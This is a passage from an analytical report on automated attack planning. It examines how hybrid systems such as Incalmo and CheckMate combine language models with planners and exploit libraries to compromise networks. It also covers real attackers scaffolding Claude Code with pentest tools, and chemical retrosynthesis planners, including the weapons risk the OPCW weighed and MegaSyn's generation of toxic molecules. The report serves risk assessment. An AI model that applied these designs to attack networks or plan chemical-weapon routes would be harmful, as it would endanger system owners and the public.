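Mayhem combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, which treats a program's input as an unknown and works out which values would make the program behave in a certain way. Suppose a program reads a 32-bit number x, calculates 3x + 7 and crashes if the result is 100. Random inputs would cause the crash about once in 4.3 billion tries. Symbolic execution follows the program to the crash, collects the condition 3x + 7 = 100 and passes it to a solver, which returns x = 31. But each yes-or-no decision in a program can double the number of paths to examine, so 40 decisions can produce about a trillion paths. Fuzzing is much faster per attempt and gets through the easy parts of a program, so the two methods work well together.

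This is search over the behaviour of a program, while the planners above search over moves in a network. In a network model, a state records which machines the attacker controls, and someone has to write down what each action requires and does. In program analysis, a state is the contents of the program's memory, and the steps are the program's own instructions. The processor's design already defines exactly what those instructions do, so Mayhem did not need an expert to write a domain model for each new program.

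DARPA did, however, simplify the environment by running the programs on a special operating system that offered only seven basic services, where an ordinary one offers hundreds. A program on a normal computer also depends on files, networks and other software, which an analyst has to model or leave out.

After its victory, Mayhem entered the hacking contest at the DEF CON conference against 14 human teams. The organisers used the same simplified operating system, which should have suited it. Mayhem finished last, although it was ahead of some human teams for part of the contest. That result is ten years old and a poor guide to what machines can do now. DARPA's next contest of this kind, which ended in 2025, added language models.

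The Cyber Grand Challenge also did not require a machine to move through a network. *Automated Penetration Testing* (Skandylas and Asplund, 2024) accepts that the contest demonstrated automated attacks, but rates it below the network planners on a NATO scale of autonomy, reserving the higher levels for systems that reason about what to do next as an attack unfolds. That rating seems a little harsh, since the machines had to decide for themselves when to patch and when to attack.

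### Do these systems already automate attack chains?

People who doubt that language models add much danger sometimes point out that older systems "already automate attack chains", and they are partly right. In 2010, Core Impact could plan and carry out a chain of exploits, and by 2018 Caldera could take over a laboratory network.

ADAPT, which Skandylas and Asplund built without a language model, is probably the best example. The classical planners had been held back by needing a complete model of the network in advance, but ADAPT starts with no knowledge of the target. It repeatedly observes the system, decides what to try next and runs existing attack tools. It worked without human help against two practice machines and a realistic virtual network for training penetration testers. Skandylas and Asplund report that it was faster than the early language-model systems and broke into more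 services.

But practice machines contain flaws planted for students to find, and ADAPT relied on tools that could already exploit them. A well-maintained company network is a harder target. In *HARMer*, Enoch, Huang and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier attack planners and found that few had driven an automated attack, while the others had not run on real networks. Skandylas and Asplund likewise list the earlier planning work as tested only in simulation. That understates the work of Core Security, which has used planning commercially for years. But its customers own the networks they test and can supply the information the planner needs.

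The claim also conflates automation with planning. The Morris worm had no planner, yet in 1988 it spread through thousands of computers by trying a few fixed methods on each one. Attackers can automate a chain of attack steps without planning it, as long as the same few steps work almost everywhere. A planner becomes useful when the right sequence differs from one network to the next, but the published successes in such cases depend on information or access that an outsider would first have to get.

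If automated planners already let unskilled outsiders break into unfamiliar networks, a language model that did the same would add little marginal risk. The published record doesn't show that planners do this, so an evaluator who assumed it would overestimate the existing risk and underestimate what a language model adds.

There seems to be no public report of criminals using a planner like the ones described here. That is weak evidence against occasional use, or use by a government, because a planner can run on the attacker's own computer and investigators mostly see what happened on the victim's network. The traces there would look much the same whether a person or a planner had chosen the steps.

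It is better evidence against widespread use, because criminals sell and leak popular tools and investigators eventually find them. Criminals have long used unlicensed copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial penetration-testing product, and in 2024 a police operation coordinated by Europol shut down hundreds of servers running it. According to Skandylas and Asplund, Cobalt Strike can carry out attacks but cannot decide what to attack next. Criminals found it useful anyway, presumably because they could make those decisions themselves.

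Criminals have apparently not used automated planners, and lack of access can't explain why. Free planners have been available for decades, and Hoffmann notes that the 2008 International Planning Competition included a domain based on the work of Boddy and colleagues. The more likely explanation is that most criminals don't need a planner. It does not supply working exploits or knowledge of the network, and an intruder who has both can usually see what to do next.

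## Hybrid systems in cybersecurity

A classical planner cannot read an error message, interpret an unfamiliar web page or write a command that nobody has prepared for it. A language model can do all of this, but it tends to lose track of a long operation. Several research groups have therefore joined language models to planners and other conventional security software. Testing the parts separately would not measure any capability that comes from combining them.

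### Dividing the work

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025) uses a language model to plan attacks and ordinary programs to carry them out. The model can request five broad kinds of task, such as scanning a network or taking over a particular machine. It writes a short Python function that requests one or more tasks, and the programs turn each request into detailed commands using a library of known exploits. Other programs record what the attack has discovered and search that record for possible routes to a target. The model can look up facts as needed, so it doesn't have to reread everything that has happened so far.

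*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) describes CheckMate, a system built around a symbolic planner. Its developers supply a library of attack actions with preconditions and effects. At each step, the planner works out which actions are possible. A language model selects one, carries it out by following a prepared instruction, and translates the outcome into facts that the planner uses to update the list of possible actions.

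Like Caldera, CheckMate does not need complete information before it starts. Its planning model leaves the effect of a scan blank, and the language model fills it in after the scan.

| Job | Incalmo | CheckMate |
|---|---|---|
| Work out which steps are possible | Language model, helped by a route-search program | Symbolic planner |
| Choose the next step | Language model | Language model |
| Carry it out | Conventional programs | Language model, with prepared instructions |
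| Interpret the result | Conventional programs, then the language model | Mostly the language model |
| Remember what has happened | Conventional programs | Symbolic planner |

The language model usually chooses the next step in both designs, so they are not exact opposites. CheckMate's planner also solves an easier problem than most planners do, because actions in the published algorithm add facts to the state and never remove any. Many heuristics use the same simplification. The simplification does little harm here, because attackers seldom lose a machine they have taken over, but it suggests that the planner mainly contributes a full list of options and a reliable memory rather than difficult search.

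The planner's guarantees are also weaker than they look because they depend on its records, many of which a language model writes. The planner will not overlook an action whose preconditions hold according to those records, but if the model misreads a result, the planner will treat the mistake as a fact.

### Incalmo on 40 networks

To test Incalmo, Singer and colleagues built MHBench, a benchmark of 40 emulated networks with 22 to 50 hosts (computers) each. They designed ten by hand, some based on public reports of real breaches such as the 2017 theft of personal data from the credit bureau Equifax, and used a program to generate the layouts of the other 30. The attacker has to copy important files out of the network or gain full control of important machines. Each system had five attempts per network and 75 minutes per attempt.

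Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks when its planner was Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from the American company Anthropic. The best baseline, which succeeded on three, used the same model and a prompt written with help from a security expert, but the model had to write every command itself. Incalmo's successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

The definition of success was generous, since a system had to reach only one target in one of its five attempts. Incalmo reached every target on only nine networks, and at least half the targets on 21. It was fairly dependable, though, and reached at least one target in all five attempts on 28 networks. The baseline never reached more than 24% of the targets on any network.

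Singer and colleagues examined the baseline's failures on a subset of ten networks. Depending on the model and the network, between 47% and 90% of its commands were irrelevant to the attack. It also carried out up to 41% of the relevant tasks incorrectly, and one early mistake could keep it from finding anything further along the route. Its record of past output kept growing, in one case to about 54,000 tokens (pieces of text that a language model processes), which probably made it harder for the model to keep to a plan.

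They also ran Caldera on these ten networks. It came with a library of more than 1,000 actions and several methods of choosing among them, none of which used a language model. Caldera failed on all ten, and it often attacked the machine it was supposed to attack from. The larger language models succeeded on two when they wrote their own commands, while Incalmo succeeded on six to nine, depending on which model did the planning.

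Caldera's failure does not show how a classical planner would have performed, because its developers had largely given up detailed preconditions and effects by then, and none of its strategies was a classical planner with a good domain model. Its components were still useful, and Incalmo reused Caldera's software for controlling captured machines.

### What Incalmo's parts contributed

A library of working exploits should help a language model, so Singer and colleagues tested whether the library alone explained the result by removing parts of Incalmo one at a time. One version replaced the five broad tasks with 19 narrower actions from the same library, which Incalmo uses to carry out the broad tasks. They tried this version with ten language models on all ten networks, and it never succeeded; the models had the individual tools but could not assemble them into an attack.

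In another version, language models replaced the conventional programs. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 doing both the planning and the execution, Incalmo failed on all three networks tested. When the model replaced only one of the programs, Incalmo could still succeed, depending on which one was replaced. Each replacement was limited to ten interactions per task, so a higher limit might have improved the results.

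Removing the planning model's access to the shared record and the route search had a smaller effect. Incalmo succeeded on one to five fewer networks, depending on the model. The programs that carried out the tasks kept their access, so the record and the search contributed more than this experiment shows.

The choice of language model mattered little. Small models such as Claude Haiku 3.5 succeeded on nine of the ten networks between them when they planned for Incalmo, while larger models that wrote their own commands succeeded on two. Singer and colleagues concluded that the level at which a model plans is more important than its size.

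That conclusion casts doubt on any evaluation that tests a model with a plain command line and no specialised software. On MHBench, such a test would have rated Sonnet 4 as nearly harmless. The conclusion also suggests that choosing among five broad tasks isn't very hard, if models of such different ability can all do it. Singer and colleagues did not compare the language models with a classical planner on the same five tasks, so their results don't show how much of the planning required a language model. Incalmo is strong evidence that conventional software can make a language model more dangerous, but that software mostly executes plans rather than making them.

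Several features of MHBench made the attacks easier than real ones. The networks had no defenders, and every attack relied on known vulnerabilities with existing exploits. A well-maintained network might have none of these flaws. Anthropic, which took part in the research, described an earlier version of Incalmo that fully compromised five of ten networks and partly compromised four more. The company acknowledged that the team had built some of Incalmo's tools with these scenarios in mind, and that threatening real networks would require new tools.

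Incalmo also depended on the cooperation of model providers. In 2025, Singer and colleagues could not test GPT-5 because safeguards on OpenAI's public service blocked the attacks, and the openly available models they tried, DeepSeek and Llama 3, could not follow the instructions or issue correct commands. The safeguard finding is encouraging because it shows that the provider of a hosted model can interrupt a hybrid even when all its other parts run on the attacker's own computer. The finding about open models is probably out of date.

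### CheckMate and Claude Code

CheckMate was tested against stronger competition than Incalmo. Wang and colleagues compared it mainly with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which lets a Claude model run commands and respond to the results. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model than the one in most of the Incalmo tests, and found that Claude Code with this model outperformed four systems built specially for penetration testing.

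Wang and colleagues tested CheckMate on 120 targets drawn at random from Vulhub, a public collection of deliberately vulnerable applications, and disguised the targets so that a model could not recognise the collection. CheckMate obtained an interactive session, which lets an attacker keep issuing commands on the target, in 88% of its attempts. They reported that its success rate was more than 20% above Claude Code's.

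Wang and colleagues measured cost and time on 20 tasks that both systems could solve. CheckMate needed $0.68 and 7.75 minutes on average, 53% less money and 54% less time than Claude Code, which needed roughly $1.45 and 17 minutes. An extra 77 cents would deter hardly anyone with a harmful purpose, so CheckMate's greater consistency probably matters more. When they ran each task three times, CheckMate succeeded every time, while Claude Code failed at least once on a quarter of the tasks.

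CheckMate broke into one target in three steps, while Claude Code took 26. Claude Code lost time by scanning the same machine in several overlapping ways, dropping approaches it had only half tried and working at length on exploits poorly suited to the software it had found. A list of the available options, with a record of what has already been done, prevents much of this.

But three steps is a very short plan. The usual argument for adding a planner is that language models lose track of long operations. Vulhub hardly tests this, because a typical target is a single vulnerable application with no other machines to reach through it. The early attack planners could find plans of more than 60 steps, and CheckMate has not yet shown an advantage over a language model on plans anywhere near that long.

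It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the planner. Unlike Claude Code, CheckMate has a planner and a library of expert-made actions with predefined command structures. Wang and colleagues compared CheckMate with two other versions of Claude Code, one that could search a database of more than 14,000 security tools and templates and one that kept its plan in a structured file. CheckMate was cheaper, faster and more consistent than both.

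Neither comparison isolates the planner's effect, because neither tests Claude Code with the same ready-made actions and no planner. A model that finds a tool in a database still has to work out how to use it, whereas CheckMate's actions are nearly complete. The savings could therefore come largely from writing fewer commands, which Wang and colleagues list among the benefits of their design.

Claude Code did depend heavily on its model in these tests. With OpenAI's smaller o4-mini in place of Sonnet 4.5, it never confirmed a specific weakness in any target. Incalmo, by contrast, worked with small models. Expert-made software may therefore matter most for weak models, including those that would be judged safe when tested on their own.

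### Tools, search and memory

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, came closer to separating tools from planning. They examined 200 failed attempts by five existing systems. In 42% of them, the system had the right idea but lacked a tool or used one wrongly. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but searched badly, for example by forgetting a password it had already found or by pursuing one hopeless approach until it filled its context window. These failures dominated on tasks with more than five steps.

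Deng and colleagues' own system, PentestGPT v2, gives a language model a set of security tools, a tree search and a memory outside the model. The search estimates how difficult each branch will be and abandons those that look hopeless. It makes some of the decisions that a planner would, but this is not classical planning because the system has no domain model. Deng and colleagues added the parts one at a time, using GPT-5.2 throughout.

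| Parts included | Web security exercises solved (of 104) | Practice machines fully controlled (of 13) | Hosts compromised on one network (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with a command line | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| Tools added | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Search added | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| Memory added | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tools helped most with the web exercises, which usually take one to three steps, and made no difference on the network, where search and memory each gained one more host. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single network of five machines, and the parts might have contributed differently if added in another order. It agrees with the Incalmo experiment in which language models had 19 narrow tools and made no progress. Expert tools can therefore account for much of a hybrid's advantage on short tasks, which made up most of CheckMate's test, but on networks of many machines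 something has to keep the operation organised.

Better models make some of this help unnecessary. When Deng and colleagues ran the five older systems with GPT-4o, they solved between 27% and 39% of the web exercises. With GPT-5, they solved between 40% and 49%, so every system did better with GPT-5 than any had with GPT-4o. The gap between the best and worst systems also shrank, from 12 points to 9. Much of the older software compensated for weaknesses, such as a short memory for text, that are less severe in newer models.

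Incalmo's and CheckMate's advantages may have shrunk in the same way, since both were measured with 2025 models, and newer models have completed practice networks without a separate planner. But at the end of 2025, models still needed help with long operations. Even with GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, the older systems compromised at most two of the five hosts, while PentestGPT v2 compromised up to four.

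PentestGPT v2 was much weaker when no documentation existed. The one practice machine it could not take over used a custom communication protocol, and the search stopped after three failed attempts because it could not distinguish an unfamiliar problem from an unsolvable one. In a live hacking competition in 2025, the system solved ten of 13 new machines and placed in the top 100 of 8,036 participants, but it solved neither of the two machines in the hardest category.

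Language models might also help planners by writing the domain model. *CVE2AP* tested this on public descriptions of software flaws, and a planner could find a plan in at most 78.6% of the domain models that *CVE2AP* produced. A plan found this way may not work on a real system.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

Incalmo and CheckMate exploit flaws that are already known. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the successor to the 2016 contest that Mayhem won, tested hybrids that look for new flaws. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source software, and each team's system had to find and fix them without human help. Seven of the original 42 teams reached the final, whose results DARPA announced in August 2025. Each finalist could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The systems had no general internet access, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account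 of its design, so they could not look up answers.

Together, the finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% and patched 25%. The finalists' systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and later analysis raised that count to 25.

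DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task. This is much lower than the cost of fixing a flaw, because DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task success as any accepted submission, including an input that triggers a flaw or a correct verdict on a bug report. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. The seven teams often paid to solve the same problem, so a single good system would presumably cost less per flaw. Language models accounted for $82,000 of the total, less than a quarter.

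Most teams combined fuzzing with language models. The models read the code, suggested where flaws might be, and wrote small programs to generate promising inputs. Fuzzers then tried variations at high speed, and five teams gave their fuzzers the models' failed attempts as starting points. A crash proved that the program had a flaw, regardless of the model's reasoning. The target program thus played the same role as the external checker in LLM-Modulo, and wrong guesses did little harm.

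Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) wrote the fullest post-mortem, *SoK*. Some of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team. To test the older technology alone, they ran ordinary fuzzers on all 63 planted flaws in laboratory conditions. The fuzzers found 34. They found 30 of the 40 flaws in C software but only 4 of the 23 in Java, partly because the Java programs accepted only inputs in complicated formats.

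Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzers had missed, and together they found 22 different ones. In 15 of those 22 cases, the task came with a recent change to the code, which showed the system roughly where to look. Plain fuzzing could also have found the other 32 of the 54 flaws found in the final, at least in ideal conditions, so an evaluation that credited everything the contest's systems did to language models would be badly wrong.

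Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the 22 extra flaws to language models, because those were the main addition the teams shared. Three teams added little else to basic fuzzing, and all three found flaws that fuzzing had missed. The reasoning is sensible, but Zhang and colleagues only compared the systems' designs and did not rerun the systems with the language models switched off.

The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied on traditional fuzzing and program analysis to find flaws and gave language models only supporting jobs. It came second in this part of the contest with 70.1 points, behind Team Atlanta with 79.6 and well ahead of the third-place team with 54.3. It lost most of its points for patches because of a software error, and finished sixth overall.

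None of these scores measures technique alone, because several systems broke down during the 143-hour final. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed two of the leading systems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability explains most of the difference in scores, and that a system that reliably ran plain fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three.

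Language models were far more important for patching, where the automatic checks were less reliable. A patch can stop the crash, pass every available test and still leave the flaw in place or break something else. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to Claude Code and to a simple patching agent. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, experts rejected 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the simple agent's. Even the teams with good records submitted some faulty patches that had passed the checks.

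An attacker doesn't need to patch flaws, so they would use only the half of these systems that finds them. For that task, a crash is a reliable sign of a flaw, and the older methods are strong. But turning a crash into a working attack takes more work. The 2016 contest required machines to exploit flaws in their rivals' software, while the 2025 final required only an input that made the program misbehave.

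DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software and paid them to keep using the systems. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in widely used software, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Anyone can download the systems, but running them at full capacity requires a large cloud budget and access to a good language model.

### Orchestration in real attacks

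All of these results come from laboratories and contests. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides the most detailed public evidence of real misuse. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and compares each user's requests to Claude with the techniques listed in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques.

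Most of these users wanted help with preparation. Two thirds (560) used Claude to develop malware, and only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network, the main activity in Incalmo's tests. But use inside networks was growing. Guru and colleagues gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100, and the share with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

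In this study, the number of techniques an attacker used was only weakly related to their risk score, although security teams often judge attackers partly by that number. The clearest example is the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and received the maximum score of 100, but it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users.

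The group stood out for its orchestration, the way it linked the stages of an attack. It had built a scaffold that connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source penetration-testing tools, so the model could choose and run one step after another with little human input. Much as in Incalmo, a language model did the planning and conventional software did much of the execution. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) predicts that such scaffolding will remain a sign of high risk after the individual techniques have become common.

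That prediction is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly this one campaign. ATT&CK has no category for orchestration, so the study counts techniques but not how many of the 832 users had built a similar scaffold. The risk score is partly circular because it rises with the model's contribution to the harm. Users who let Claude operate inside a network would therefore tend to score highly even if they did no more damage than others. Guru and colleagues also selected accounts with enough detail to analyse, which may not be typical of all the accounts Anthropic banned.

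Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026. The attackers in its cyber cases did not use the company's more powerful Fable or Mythos models either.

The 832-account study mentions no attacker with a classical planner, but a planner that ran separately from Claude might not appear in Anthropic's records. An attacker using a hybrid like CheckMate would be easier to detect, because the planner's options and the results of each step would pass through the language model, where the provider could notice them.

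## Software that plans chemical syntheses

A network planner needs a new description of each network, but a chemical reaction generally works the same way in any competent laboratory. A software company can therefore build one domain model from published chemistry and sell it to every customer. The user draws a molecule, and the program looks for a route, a series of reactions that makes the molecule from commercially available materials. The user writes no preconditions or effects, so the main obstacle to using planners in other fields is mostly absent here. The harder questions are how often the routes work and how much skill they require.

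### Working backwards from a molecule

Chemists call this kind of planning retrosynthesis because it works backwards from the target molecule to simpler materials. Elias Corey, who later won a Nobel Prize for developing the method, published an early program for it with Todd Wipke in 1969.

Chemistry students often make isoamyl acetate, an ester that smells of bananas. Esters form when an alcohol and an acid join and give off water. Working backwards, a program cuts the bond between the alcohol and acid parts and gets isoamyl alcohol and acetic acid, the acid in vinegar. Suppliers sell both, so the search ends after one step. If the catalogue had no acetic acid, the program would look for a reaction that produces it. One such reaction starts from ethanol, and the route would then have two steps.

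In planning terms, a state is a list of molecules the chemist still needs, an action is a reaction run in reverse, and the goal is a list of molecules that can all be bought. One reaction is enough to make a molecule, but that reaction needs all of its starting materials, so a single unobtainable ingredient rules it out. With 50 plausible reactions for each molecule, there are about 16 billion (50⁶) ways to choose six steps, even if every reaction leaves only one molecule to make. *RetroAgent* (2026) points out that a poor early choice can lead the search to a region where no feasible route exists.

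Reaction rules have preconditions too. A rule for making esters has to specify which groups of atoms must be present and which others would react first and spoil the result. A program whose rules don't list the second kind will propose reactions that fail in the lab, much as the faulty delivery model let a driver in York load a package in Leeds. Developers either ask chemists to write these rules or have a program learn them from published reactions.

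### Rules written by chemists

Bartosz Grzybowski and his colleagues spent more than a decade building Chematica, the best-known planner with hand-written rules. Chemists wrote tens of thousands of these rules, noting which parts of a molecule would interfere with each reaction. The German company Merck KGaA bought Chematica in 2017 and now sells it as Synthia.

In *Efficient Syntheses of Diverse, Medicinally Relevant Targets Planned by Computer and Executed in the Laboratory* (2018), Klucznik, Mikulak-Klucznik and colleagues used Chematica to plan routes to eight molecules, seven of them commercially valuable and one a natural product. Chemists made all eight, and some of the routes were cheaper or gave more product than earlier methods. This is good evidence that computer-planned routes can work, but weak evidence of how often they do, because there were only eight targets and the developers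 helped to choose them.

Syntheses of natural products are harder to plan, because a good route sometimes makes the molecule more complicated in one step to simplify it greatly in the next. An ordinary heuristic discourages such steps. *Computational planning of the synthesis of complex natural products* (2020) describes how Mikulak-Klucznik and colleagues programmed Chematica to look for useful combinations of steps. In a blind test, expert chemists largely failed to tell Chematica's routes from published human ones. Chemists completed three of its natural-product routes in the laboratory.

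### Rules learned from published reactions

*Planning chemical syntheses with deep neural networks and symbolic AI* (Segler, Preuss and Waller, 2018) describes a program that extracted its rules from about 12 million published reactions, which avoided years of writing them by hand. The program used Monte Carlo tree search to combine the reactions into routes. One neural network suggested promising reactions, a second rejected those unlikely to work, and a third quickly simulated the rest of a route to estimate whether it would reach purchasable materials. The program found routes for almost twice as many molecules as a traditional search with hand-designed heuristics, and was about 30 times faster.

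Segler and colleagues showed 45 chemists pairs of routes to nine molecules, one planned by the program and one published, without revealing which was which. The chemists chose the program's route 57% of the time, which was not a statistically significant preference. Nobody carried out the program's routes, so the test measured only how convincing they looked to chemists. Chematica's laboratory results are stronger evidence that planned routes work, but Segler's method is much easier to copy and update.

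Chemists mostly publish reactions that succeed, so networks that learn rules from published reactions have few examples of what interferes with a reaction. Segler and colleagues had to generate artificial examples of failed reactions to train the second network. Hand-written rules partly avoid this problem.

The method spread quickly. In 2020 the drug company AstraZeneca released AiZynthFinder, an open-source planner that typically finds a route in under ten seconds. Like the classical planners, these programs can run on the user's own computer.

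### Language models choose the route

Until recently, most planners combined a model that suggests individual reactions with a search program that chooses which suggestions to follow. In *Rachel* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a language model, GPT-5.5, makes those choices instead. It can also propose reactions of its own, and it decides when to change strategy. Conventional software applies each proposed change to a model of the molecule, checks for errors such as atoms that appear from nowhere, and records the route so far.

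Li and colleagues tested Rachel on 120 molecules from a standard benchmark and 25 difficult ones from recent research. Scientists published 24 of the difficult ones after GPT-5.5's training data ended, so the answers were unlikely to be in that data. A route counted as complete only if a later check found a supplier for every starting material, except certain reagents that chemists prepare on the spot.

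| Method | Standard molecules completed (of 120) | Difficult molecules completed (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Rachel (GPT-5.5 with checks and a record of the route) | 111 | 24 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 95 | 15 |
| AOT\* (language model with tree search) | 95 | 14 |
| SyntheLite (language model's outline guides a rule-based search) | 83 | 6 |

Testing GPT-5.5 alone would have captured most of Rachel's ability on the standard molecules but less than two thirds of it on the difficult ones. AOT\*, which adds a tree search, did no better than GPT-5.5 alone.

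The language model was also essential. When Li and colleagues replaced its choices with simple rules, such as always taking the highest-scoring reaction, Rachel completed only 6 to 15 of the 120 routes. But these rules commit to one option at a time without comparing whole routes, as a real planner would, so the experiment does not show that a language model beats a good search program. It does suggest that revising the plan matters, and the model did so for 23 of the 25 difficult molecules but only 35 of the 120 standard ones.

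A complete route is only a proposal, and Li and colleagues did not test any routes in a laboratory. They used two separate programs to predict what each reaction would produce, for the 58 standard molecules that all four methods in the table had completed. Both programs included the intended product among their top ten predictions for 57% of Rachel's steps, compared with 72% for the benchmark's reference routes. For Rachel's routes to the difficult molecules, the figure was 22%. The prediction programs may just be inaccurate on unfamiliar chemistry, but the low figure is a reason to doubt that all 24 completed routes would work.

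Specialised software may still be better at predicting reactions. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* lists an October 2026 post in which the company reports that its chemistry system, Maria, predicts outcomes up to three times as accurately as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Molecule.one sells Maria, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

Few of these systems use the formal planning languages common in other planning software. *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning* (2026) notes that chemistry researchers have paid little attention to turning a language model's output into a form a planner can execute directly. This may be one reason why planning researchers and chemical risk researchers seldom cite each other's work.

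### The OPCW's report

Retrosynthesis software has received more official attention than most other planning software. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, asked a working group of 15 experts to study AI during 2025. The group published its findings in March 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence*.

The group concluded that planning tools can lower the technical barriers to planning a synthesis and shorten the search for a workable route. The tools can help a user discover routes, select reagents and improve reaction conditions. The group's report does not claim that software removes the difficulty of making a dangerous chemical.

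The tools come as cloud services, company software, open-source programs and parts of automated laboratories. Some suppliers do little or nothing to verify their users. The group recommended that OPCW staff keep an up-to-date list of suppliers, paying special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification. Staff should then contact the suppliers, explain the risks and encourage safeguards. Suppliers could check users' identities, block requests for prohibited chemicals or test a tool for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

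The group also wants a list of warning signs to help national authorities recognise misuse. Its suggestions include unusual patterns of requests on planning platforms and anonymous access for sensitive questions. These signs could give a cloud service reason to examine an account, but they would not help detect misuse of an open-source planner on a private computer. Outreach to the developers of such planners could still influence what they release next.

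Regulators can use the same software to find gaps in their controls. Authorities control many chemicals by name, and a planner might find a route to a weapon that avoids all the listed materials. The OPCW report recommends looking for these gaps before someone else finds them. Automated search lets regulators examine thousands of possibilities and decide which deserve new controls. They would need to protect the results carefully, since a list of gaps would be equally useful to an attacker.

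The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so most of this depends on cooperation from companies and governments. But it has kept the subject on its agenda, and its annual workshop in Seoul focused on AI for the first time in June 2026, according to Indian Chemical News' *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul* (2026).

### Whether a route is enough

Some experts have gone much further than the working group. Heydenrych's 2025 article *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons* described an OPCW conference held in Rabat in October 2024. According to Heydenrych, the most important message on AI and chemistry was that openly available retrosynthesis programs can enable people with limited chemistry knowledge to make chemicals that previously required professionals. Heydenrych considered this a clear threat because it could give terrorists easier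 access to chemical weapons.

The article describes no experiment in which novices used the programs, and it notes that checking the programs' output takes some expertise. A person who can't tell a good route from a bad one may not get far with them.

According to the OPCW report, illicit synthesis has historically been difficult because, besides a route, it requires tacit skill and access to materials, specialised equipment and supply chains. Tacit skill is the practical knowledge chemists gain by fixing failed reactions, improving them and making larger quantities. Planning software can suggest different materials, but it cannot supply them, and it does not teach anyone to notice that a reaction is going wrong.

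The effect of small errors grows with the length of a route. Rachel's routes averaged about six steps for the 58 shared molecules and 13 for the difficult ones. Suppose each step has an 80% chance of working as written. A six-step route then works without changes 26% of the time (0.8⁶), and a 13-step route about 5% of the time (0.8¹³). Skilled chemists do much better because they can repair a failed step, while a novice with the same route may be stuck at the first failure.

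The OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025) reports that Mariella Steinöcker, a master's student in Vienna working with the Austrian armed forces, used six planning tools to find routes to two controlled chemicals, both small molecules that would be relatively easy to make. The tools produced 34 routes. Steinöcker rated them for feasibility, safety, cost and skill, then tested two routes to each chemical in the laboratory. Some reactions produced the intended product. Others failed because the software was wrong, the results were not reproducible or the technical standards were too low.

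This experiment gives some support to both sides. Steinöcker judged that several of the routes needed only basic laboratory skills in principle, and some of those attempted worked. But someone with chemical training had already narrowed the 34 proposals to four, and the targets were easier than most. Steinöcker concluded that problems with purity, reproducibility and technical requirements still limited the tools, although better and more accessible software was lowering the barriers to misuse.

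History also suggests that producing a chemical weapon is harder than finding a synthesis route. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained chemists, plenty of money and a purpose-built factory, but it struggled to produce chemical weapons and never reached the scale it planned (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011, *Aum Shinrikyo*). A synthesis planner would have done little to solve its main problems. The cult still killed 13 people in the subway, so the difficulty of production limits the danger but doesn't remove it.

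These constraints could weaken. The American company On Demand Pharmaceuticals has software that can guide people without expertise through making a medicine step by step. When the company presented its work to the OPCW group, members noted that experts still have to design the process first. Someone with a good procedure may therefore need less skill than before to follow it, but designing and testing that procedure remains difficult.

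Automated laboratories could remove more of the manual work. A cloud laboratory uses its own equipment to run experiments that customers specify over the internet. The OPCW report cites a RAND study that identified 15 organisations offering such services. If customers never handle the materials, authorities that monitor purchases of chemicals and equipment may see only part of the customers' activity, but the laboratory's operator sees every job and can refuse it. In September 2025, members of the group agreed that making and handling toxic chemicals still required substantial human expertise, even with automation, and that this limited the immediate risk.

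Controls on materials remain useful however good the software is. In December 2026 the OPCW published advice to help companies check their customers and spot suspicious orders. Indian Chemical News' *OPCW launches KYC guidelines to prevent diversion of chemicals for illicit use* (2026) reports that online trade and more complex supply chains have made such orders harder to monitor.

On this evidence, planning software probably helps a trained chemist more than a novice. A chemist can recognise a bad suggestion, adapt a good one and save weeks of reading. The claim reported from Rabat may become true as laboratory automation improves, but the published tests do not yet support it.

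### The MegaSyn experiment

People often cite an experiment by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, published in 2022, as proof that AI can already make chemical weapons. A Swiss conference had invited the company to speak about how someone might misuse drug-discovery software. The company's program MegaSyn, which designs possible medicines, normally avoids toxic molecules. The researchers had it look for them instead, and it generated about 40,000 candidates in under six hours.

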